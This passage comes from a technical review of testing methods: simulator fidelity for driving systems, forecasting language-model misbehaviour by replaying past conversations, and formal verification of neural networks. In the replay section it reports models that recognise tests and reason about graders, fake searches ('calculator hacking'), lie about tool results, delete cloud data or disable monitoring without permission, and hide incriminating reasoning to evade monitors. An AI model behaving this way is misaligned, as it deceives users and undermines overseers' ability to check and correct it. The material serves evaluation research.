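Physical tests are slow. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for a day to set up and run roughly 25 tests. Running the same test in two simulators is a faster check. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes this for a pedestrian-detection system in two industrial simulators, and Stocco and colleagues cite it as a case of low agreement.

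In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) use such disagreements to save time. They run a sample of scenarios in both a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one, then train a classifier to predict where the two will give the same verdict. The search for failures uses the fast simulator where the classifier predicts agreement and the slow one elsewhere. In tests with two driving systems, this method found 2.1 times as many failures as searching with the slow simulator alone, counting only failures that the slow simulator confirmed.

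The detailed simulator is the reference here, so the results don't show whether those failures would happen on a road. If two simulators disagree, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree because they share a mistake. The same classifier could in principle learn where a simulator agrees with a test track, but it would need many more paired track tests than any of the studies above included.

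### Simulators that learn from recordings

Engineers used to build simulated streets by hand. Learned simulators instead generate camera images, other sensor data or traffic from recordings of real driving. Some translate rendered images into realistic ones, and others reconstruct a recorded street so engineers can view it from new positions. By 2021, Stocco and colleagues had cited SurfelGAN, a Waymo method that generates sensor data without hand-modelled objects. Such methods reduce the visible difference between simulated and real images and let engineers change a recorded event, for instance by moving a pedestrian closer.

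A realistic appearance is weak evidence that simulated images are faithful to the real world. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress in their 2026 review that a generated observation is still synthetic, even when the generator learned from real data. Stocco and colleagues used a better test for the image translator in their study. They trained a second network on translated images to estimate a car's position on the track, then tried it on 6,638 real images with known positions. Its average error was 2.3 centimetres, or 4% of the road's width. This supports using the translated images to locate the car on that track, but it does not show that a driving network would fail on the same images in simulation and in the real world.

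A simulator may underestimate failures if it and the network under test learned from similar recordings, because both may then have the same gaps. Suppose wheelchair users appear at night in one scene in 10,000, and a detector misses 20% of them. Those misses alone give a failure probability of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ per scene. A simulator trained on few examples of wheelchair users may draw them to look more like ordinary pedestrians. If the detector misses only 1% of the simulated ones, the simulated figure is $10^{-6}$, which is 20 times too low, and simulating more scenes would not correct it.

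A traffic model learned from recordings can have a similar fault. It may predict typical driving well but rarely produce the reckless manoeuvres that cause crashes, and a driving system trained on the same recordings may also be unprepared for them.

Training the generator and the detector on separate recordings helps only if the two sets have different gaps. If both sets come from one fleet, both will lack the situations that fleet rarely encounters. A more direct check is to hold back real recordings of rare events, recreate them with the generator, and run the detector on both versions. If the detector misses 20 of 100 real wheelchair users but only one of the 100 recreated ones, the simulated tests understate how often it fails. This check cannot reveal errors in situations that nobody has recorded.

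### What simulation can still do

Finding failures requires much less simulator fidelity than estimating their probability. A simulated failure is a hypothesis that engineers can test on a track, as Fremont and colleagues did, and a failure confirmed there is real even if the simulator is inaccurate. They could also see what to fix from the logs of their six unsafe track runs. In four of those runs, the planner had kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and driving on.

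Simulation also allows tests that would be too dangerous to run ethically with real people, such as sending a car towards pedestrians thousands of times to find out when it fails to stop.

A simulator can also compare two versions of a system under identical conditions, which greatly reduces the effect of chance. Suppose the old version fails in 150 of a million simulated encounters and the new one in 130. If the two versions were tested on different encounters, the difference of 20 would have a standard error of about 17, so it could easily be due to chance. If they were tested on the same million encounters and both failed in 120 of them, the old version failed alone in 30 and the new one alone in 10. The standard error of the difference is then only about 6, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

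Some of the simulator's errors also cancel in such a comparison. If it doubles the failure rate of both versions, the better one still has the lower rate. It is reasonable to assume that errors affect both versions equally when they use the same sensors in similar ways. That assumption is much less safe for systems as different as the camera-based and depth-based drivers that Lambertenghi and colleagues tested, where simulated images made the driver that was better on the harder course look worse.

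## Forecasting a language model's behaviour by replaying past conversations

The developer of a chatbot already has records of what real users wrote, whereas a driving simulator needs artificial pedestrians and drivers. In deployment simulation, the developer takes past conversations with a released model and has an unreleased model write the next reply. The share of replies that contain a given kind of misbehaviour is a forecast of how often it will occur after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared such forecasts with the rates they later measured in ChatGPT.

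### Why difficult prompts give no rate

Developers usually test a new model on prompts that experts wrote to provoke bad behaviour, or on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI calls its set of these real prompts Challenging Prompts. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed answers to 21% of the harassment prompts in this set, but harassment appeared in only about 63 of every 100,000 replies it gave ChatGPT users. In its safety report (or system card) for GPT-5.4, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average use.

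A model's failure rate on the test prompts also has no fixed ratio to its failure rate in real use. GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of the hate prompts and GPT-5.4 on 5.7%, yet their failure rates in use were almost equal, at 38 and 39 per 100,000 replies. Importance sampling cannot correct the test failure rate, because nobody knows how much more common each kind of prompt is in the test set than in real use.

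### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and testers can search this reasoning for remarks about tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an early case in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 remarked in 1% or 2% of runs that it might be in a test. According to a passage of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that Ivanov quotes, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found so many such remarks from that model that it did not think its tests gave much evidence about the model's alignment.

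Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test or from real use. For every kind of traditional test, the copy labelled at least 98.9% of conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. They also looked for metagaming, or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. It appeared in 62% to 76% of runs on alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations.

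Replayed conversations looked much more like real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the copy labelled 5.1% of them as tests, and that every measure of awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real use. This is good evidence that replay removes obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, but weaker evidence about a more capable model, which might notice subtler clues or recognise a test without writing that down.

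### How a replay works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the released model. Keep each conversation up to that message, which is called the prefix, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model, called the candidate, write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. An automated auditor does this.
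4. Fix the instructions for the grader, another language model that checks replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and publish how far off the forecast was.

Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate of some misbehaviour when model $X$ writes the next reply in conversations that users had with model $Y$, and let $r(X)$ be the rate when users talk to $X$ itself. The method uses $r(X \to Y)$ to forecast $r(X)$. If $K$ of $N$ replies are flagged, Williams and colleagues calculate the rate as $(K + \tfrac{1}{2})/(N + 1)$, so that the forecast is never exactly zero.

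They applied this to four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They used about 1.3 million conversations, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as lying about a tool's results or awareness of being tested. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

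### More or less misbehaviour than before?

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common with the new model. In nine categories of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues could make this forecast both from replay and from Challenging Prompts. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times.

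The 13 cases come from three releases, and only four involve GPT-5.4, although the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* presents the result as being about that model. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties in the extremism category, where no model failed on any prompt, so the set could not predict a direction. In the ten cases where both methods predicted a direction, replay was right 9 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times. Among the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Replay is probably better at detecting large changes, but the evidence is much weaker than the total of 12 to 7 suggests.

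### How close the rates were

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Here are some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
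| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted this almost exactly. For fabricated facts, replay was less accurate than assuming the rate would not change.

Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. GPT-5.4's rates range from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000, and with a range that wide, any forecast that gets the common and rare behaviours roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

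Williams and colleagues had registered three hypotheses in advance. The first was that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than reusing GPT-5.2's rates, and the second that it would do better than estimates based on Challenging Prompts. For a forecast $f$ and $K$ flagged replies out of $N$, the registered score was

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K \ln f + (N-K)\ln(1-f)\Big]$$

The score is lower when the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. The researchers averaged the score over categories and calculated a p-value, the chance of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if neither method were better.

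They tested both hypotheses on three sets of figures. They registered the first forecasts on 6 March, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but before looking at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they found and corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing replay against.

| Figures | Better than reusing old rates | Better than Challenging Prompts |
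|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The results did not support the first hypothesis at any stage. In the corrected figures, the misses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed the success on lying about tools. The second hypothesis has some support, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmed, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. A developer would have to rely on forecasts made before release, and those failed both tests.

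They point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which favours using the old rates as the forecast. Replay was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But a category counts as changed only if the old rate was a poor forecast, so this division favours replay. A developer also cannot know before release which categories will change.

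### The calculator error

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Replay predicted that this would nearly disappear in GPT-5.4, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast rate. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

To find the cause, they also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. This splits the error into two factors:

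$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

The first factor measures how well the simulated environment matches the real product, because it compares GPT-5.4 in the simulation with GPT-5.4 in use. The second measures the effect of using old conversations, because it compares two sets of prefixes in the same environment. The second factor was about 2.5 in the worst category, so the environment must account for an error of at least eightfold for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this.

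A developer can measure the environment's error before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000, while the real rate was 56.0. Scaling the forecast for GPT-5.4 by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the true 63.4. The correction assumes that the environment distorts both models' behaviour equally, which may not be true for a behaviour that only one of them has.

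### New kinds of misbehaviour

The third registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about one reply in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 real conversations, and the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. The auditor found nothing new in those conversations, as predicted. The conclusion depends on the auditor noticing any new behaviour that appears at least ten times.

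There is only one direct test of what the auditor can find. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the auditor found it when Williams and colleagues later used GPT-5.1 to replay conversations from GPT-5. OpenAI could therefore have caught it before release. But calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, so the test shows little about whether the auditor can find rarer ones, and Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited.

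OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would appear once on average in 200,000 replays, and not at all 37% of the time. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would still produce ten of these failures daily. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling, but have not yet tried it.

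### Agents and simulated tools

Many models now work as agents, which run programs, edit files and send requests over a network. Replaying their work is harder because the files and websites have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also risk the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, its coding agent. The simulating model could consult four things:

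- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside access
- a database of past commands and their results
- versions of network services that it could read but not change.

To test realism, the researchers showed a judge, based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a figure of 42% with GPT-5.6 Sol as both the agent and the judge, so some signs of simulation remained.

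A judge's verdict on whole sessions is also an indirect measure, because misbehaviour often follows an unexpected tool failure, and a simulation could look realistic on average while getting these moments wrong. Comparing rates of misbehaviour is more useful. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with the same model, they got rates similar to the real ones, and OpenAI describes the differences as "just about, within error bars".

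### Trying it with public conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to ChatGPT's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for letting their conversations be published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

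In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Replaying WildChat conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the rate seen in use, although the conversations predate that model by more than a year. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. This makes sense, because about two thirds of the conversations in their sample have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

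Graders usually read the chain of thought, which companies keep private. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour in the study by Williams and colleagues rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for one category, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

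Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models also ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, the two orders almost matched. This may be because ordinary misbehaviour predicts dangerous misbehaviour, but Sheahan and Carroll admit that Petri's overall scores, like the WildChat ranking, may mostly reflect ordinary faults. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

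All of this work comes from OpenAI, and no independent group appears to have repeated it. Outsiders can replay the WildChat conversations, but only OpenAI can compare the results with real use of its models.

### What replay leaves out

Each replay covers a single reply, and every earlier reply in the conversation came from the old model. Misbehaviour that builds up over many messages may therefore be less common in replays than in use. With GPT-5.4, replies that encourage emotional reliance on the chatbot were three times as common as forecast. This fits the concern, though the different prefixes can explain at most a factor of 2.5. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments, but they give no figures.

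The forecasts also apply only to part of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, software connecting directly to the models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who opt out may well discuss different things from people who don't. The comparison with real use has the same exclusions, so it cannot test whether the forecasts would hold for the excluded uses.

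People also change what they ask once a better model is available. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one in 100,000 replies in old kinds of conversation. A new capability attracts a new kind of request, which makes up 2% of use and triggers the behaviour once in 1,000 replies. The overall rate is then about three in 100,000, three times the forecast. Replaying more old conversations would not change that forecast. A traffic simulator that lacks some real situations has the same weakness.

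Williams and colleagues answer that using old prefixes caused only modest errors within the GPT-5 series, and that more recent conversations should reduce them further. They do not claim the same for a sudden jump in what a model can do, and they recommend adversarial tests alongside replay. Their caution seems right, because all four models were chatbots of the same family, released over about seven months.

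### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI now publishes results from replay when it releases a model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026, OpenAI compared a simulation using the new model with one using GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would cancel. It forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI did not correct for testing several categories. At the significance level it used, ten comparisons between identical models would produce about one false alarm.

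In the same system card, OpenAI reports that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation so much. The method's main attraction is that a developer can compare each forecast with the outcome. OpenAI could keep this comparison possible by running the old version of the simulation alongside the new one.

A forecast about agents was partly checked against real use. In replays of internal coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling monitoring, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI says it saw increases of similar size in real internal use. In one real session, an employee had approved deleting three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it substituted three others and may have destroyed unsaved work.

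The same grader produces both the forecast and the measured outcome, so a perfect match between them would not show that the rates are right. If the grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, the two rates can match while the true rate is twice as high. OpenAI also chooses the categories, writes the grader's instructions and decides which results to publish. People outside the company could check a random sample of the grader's decisions, but they would need access to private conversations.

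This problem may grow as models change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the grader flagged about half as many serious cases for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is better behaved, but the drop in flags could be partly because the grader had less evidence. Counting harmful actions, such as deleting files without being asked, would depend less on what the model writes about its reasons.

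## Formal verification and testing compared

Deployment simulation and the other testing methods run a network on one input at a time, whereas a formal verifier calculates with ranges of inputs at once. For a very small network, the verifier's calculation can be done by hand.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 10, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

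$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 12), \qquad y = 5.9 - h_1 + h_2$$

The requirement is that $y$ stays above zero for every $x$ in the range. A verifier can check this in three steps:

1. Propagate bounds. Since $x$ is never negative, the first neuron always passes its input through, and $h_1$ lies between 0 and 10. The second neuron's input lies between −12 and 8, so the neuron is undecided, and $h_2$ lies between 0 and 8. The lowest output these ranges allow is $5.9 - 10 + 0 = -4.1$. This gives no verdict, because $h_1 = 10$ requires $x = 10$, where $h_2$ is 8 and not 0.
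2. Split the undecided neuron. If it is off, $x$ is at most 6 and $y = 5.9 - x$. If it is on, $x$ is at least 6 and $y = x - 6.1$. Each case is now linear, so its lowest value lies at an end of its range. In both cases that is −0.1, at $x = 6$.
3. Run the network at $x = 6$. It returns −0.1, which confirms the counterexample.

The network fails for $x$ between 5.9 and 6.1, which is 2% of the range. Ten inputs drawn uniformly at random would all miss this stretch with probability $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. Ten passes would support a 95% upper limit of 26% on the failure probability, which is correct, but the fault would remain undetected. About 150 random tests would be needed for a 95% chance of finding it. If the failing stretch were a thousand times narrower, about 150,000 tests would be needed, while the verifier would still have only two cases to examine.

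A guided search would do much better than random tests here. The output falls steadily towards $x = 6$ from both sides, so a search that keeps lowering the output finds the failure from any starting point. Larger networks have many local minima, and such a search can stop at one that is not a failure.

If the developers change 5.9 to 6.1, the lowest output in each case becomes 0.1, and the verifier proves the requirement for every $x$ in the range.

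It could also have proved this without splitting. A ReLU's output is never below half its input, whether the neuron is on or off, so $h_2 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(2x - 12) = x - 6$. Therefore

$$y \ge 6.1 - x + (x - 6) = 0.1$$

With a multiplier of zero instead of one half, the bound would be −3.9. The strongest current verifiers search for good multipliers in every layer and split neurons only where the best bounds are still too loose.

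### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Before 2017, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, for example with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, handled the 300-node collision-avoidance networks. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and lets their values be temporarily inconsistent while it looks for a violation. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a neuron into separate cases only when repairs are not enough. In the experiments, it could ignore many of the neurons.

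Katz and colleagues proved that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never advise it when the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that, for certain inputs, small changes to the input could not alter the advice. When a property does not hold, the solver can return a counterexample, an input that violates it.

One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* turns logic puzzles into networks, which shows why the general verification problem is NP-complete. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, a single ReLU can calculate "$a$ or $b$ or $c$" as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$. A network can combine many such clauses so that its output reaches 1 only if some choice of zeros and ones satisfies them all. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be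 fast on every such puzzle, which computer scientists widely believe is impossible. The best tools still solved all 100 puzzles in the benchmark, which had up to 100 variables each.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest on 25 benchmarks. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines tuned linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It won again in 2026, when it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. A problem counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a valid counterexample. Some of the 2026 results were:

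| Networks | Parameters in each | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 6 min | 62 of 62 |
| Recognising indoor objects as the camera moves | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 3.5 min | 99 of 100 |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
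| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| VGG16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The collision-avoidance problems that could once take days to solve are now easy. PyRAT, a French verifier, took one to three seconds for each of the first 45 proofs. Of the 186 properties, 139 hold and 47 have counterexamples.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. Verification is hard when many neurons remain undecided over the input set. A small enough set leaves few undecided even in a huge network, which may explain the result for VGG16. Another benchmark uses a tool called Relusplitter to rewrite a network so that it is harder to verify but computes exactly the same function, so tests would give the same results for both versions.

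Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are hard to verify even when small. Those in the competition have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of their test images correctly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported proofs would go undetected. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The largest network in the competition is roughly the size of BERT, so these results don't suggest that anyone can verify a current language model as a whole.

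The percentages also depend on which problems the designers chose. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the competition's 60 problems on six networks trained to be easy to verify, but those problems were selected to include many hard ones. On all 60,000 test images for the same networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, it had left only 5% undecided. Such training also lowers accuracy. For changes of up to 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, the standard version of the network classifies 57% of the CIFAR10 images correctly, and the verifier can prove that the answer is both correct and stable for only 35%.

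Finding failures is easier than proving their absence. A deliberately simple competition entry called SuperSimple follows the network's gradients to look for a counterexample, then tries basic bounds. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extends verification to video classifiers, networks that model power grids, and fairness properties, such as that a credit decision stays the same when only a sensitive attribute changes. For networks too large for an exact calculation, the tool uses an inductive method based on conformal prediction, which gives a probabilistic guarantee from samples.

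### Does the property mean "safe"?

The usefulness of a proof is limited by the property it establishes. For a pedestrian detector, the usual substitute for a real specification is local robustness around photographs of pedestrians. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a small photograph can change by up to one brightness step, the set contains about $10^{1466}$ images, far more than anyone could test. But it doesn't include the same photograph made two steps brighter, or one with the pedestrian moved slightly to the left.

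Verification researchers reply that properties can describe physical quantities instead of pixels. One competition benchmark requires a proof that an object recogniser gives the same answer while a camera moves or turns. Its designers calculated the darkest and brightest value each pixel could take during the movement, and the proof must cover every combination of values within those ranges. These combinations include every image the movement could produce in the designers' model of the room, along with many it could not. However, the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

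Another benchmark joins an image generator to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that control the scene's appearance. A verifier can therefore prove statements about positions and headings without anyone having to define a taxiway in pixels. The best tools settled all 60 problems, 59 of them with proofs. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and these may differ from real camera images, which is the simulation-fidelity problem again.

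Language has no natural equivalent of a small pixel change, so the safeNLP benchmark uses paraphrases instead. It takes sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, and generates paraphrases of each. Another model turns the paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a small classifier over the smallest box that contains them all. The property failed for 662 of 1,080 boxes. Some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample is weak evidence of a real fault until someone finds a sentence that produces it. The box may also leave out paraphrases that nobody generated.

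### The system around the network

VNN-COMP's standard problems concern a network's outputs for one set of inputs, whereas accidents develop over time. ARCH-COMP, which also compares falsification tools, has a separate category for formal verification of control systems that contain networks. Sasaki distinguishes this category from VNN-COMP because it covers the behaviour of the whole loop, in which the network's output affects its next input.

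One way to prove a claim about the loop is to find a safety certificate, a function $B$ of the system's state that is positive only in safe states. The verifier then has to show that one time step never leads from a positive value to a non-positive one:

$$\text{if } B(s) > 0, \text{ then } B(\text{next}(s)) > 0$$

If the certificate $B$ is valid, a system that starts where $B$ is positive stays safe forever, so checking a property of one step covers runs of any length. The cersyve benchmark combines the certificate, the controller and the equations of motion into a single network so that an ordinary verifier can check that property. The best tools solved all 12 problems, which came from nine control tasks with two to six state variables. In half of the problems, the certificate was wrong and the tools found a counterexample.

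A proof still assumes that the equations of motion are accurate. When Curcio and colleagues flew their quadrotor in a fan's wind, only the controller with a proof failed. A real car also has human drivers around it, and nobody has reliable equations for their behavior.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, $100{,}000{,}000 + 1$ rounds back to $100{,}000{,}000$, so subtracting $100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different chips and software libraries add a network's weighted inputs in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs. If a proof leaves a margin of only $10^{-9}$ between the output and the limit, the network may cross that limit when it runs.

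This has caused trouble in the competition. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a property only if a small numerical tolerance was allowed, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both answers would count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample could overrule a proof only if it broke the exact property when run with one fixed version of the software. The organisers acknowledge that this rule makes borderline cases reproducible but does not settle which answer is right.

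Engineers can deal with rounding in several ways:

- They can prove a stronger property, with a margin larger than the greatest possible rounding error. The corrected two-neuron network, with its margin of 0.1, easily passes such a check.
- The verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the final range includes the effect of rounding. PyRAT offers this on ordinary processors.
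- A software verifier can analyse the program that runs the network, using the machine's own rounding rules. This can also catch ordinary bugs, such as reading past the end of an array. It is much harder, because every addition becomes an operation on individual bits, so the method suits only small networks.

Developers also often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, which changes the network after training. Tumlin and colleagues treat each stored weight as a range and check whether any combination of weights in those ranges changes the answer. They proved that rounding the weights in one layer of a digit classifier to 8 bits could not change the answer for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. They do not yet model rounding during the calculation itself.

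The verifier may also contain bugs. The competition now collects some of the data on false "proofs" that Littlewood and Strigini found to be missing in 2011. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in about 3,165, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples to catch faulty tools. By the usual formula for a test with one failure, the 95% upper limit on its error rate for problems like these is 0.15%. The true rate could be higher, because the organisers often learn that a proof is false only when another tool finds a counterexample.

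Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote most of the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the main track, but trust in any of these tools still rests partly on tests. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would greatly reduce the amount of code people have to trust.

### Proving what happens between tests

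Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, combined verification with simulated driving. They trained four small networks to steer a simulated car at 20 miles per hour using camera images, two on a highway and two on a city road. On each road, one network trained only in clear weather and the other also trained in fog, at night and in low sun. The networks had 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU neurons.

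At each of many positions along the road, they rendered the same view in clear conditions and in, say, full fog. They then defined a family of blended images

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The verifier handles one unknown number, $s$, at each position instead of thousands of pixels. It divides the range of $s$ into 16 pieces and bounds how far the network's steering can move from its steering on the clear image. Ghalan and colleagues average this change over the lap, allowing $s$ to differ at each position, and certify the network if the average cannot exceed 0.84 degrees in either direction. They calculate that a steering error of that size lasting 1.85 seconds would use up the car's 2.19 feet of room in the lane. They chose 1.85 seconds to fit the highway drives.

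For the three disturbed conditions, the results were:

| Road | Training | Condition | Driven in simulation | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | Stayed in lane | Certified |
| Highway | Clear only | Night, low sun | Left lane in both | Not certified in either |
| Highway | Mixed | Fog, night, low sun | Stayed in lane in all | Certified in all |
| City | Clear only | Fog, night, low sun | Left lane in all | Not certified in any |
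| City | Mixed | Fog, night | Stayed in lane in both | Not certified in either |
| City | Mixed | Low sun | Stayed in lane | Certified |

All six highway verdicts agree, but this is not an independent check, because the 1.85 seconds came from the same road. The verdicts would be the same over a fairly wide range of values. Four of the six city verdicts agree. In the other two, the verifier found that fog or darkness whose strength varied along the road could push the average too far. The drives did not test this, because the simulator applies one strength to the whole lap.

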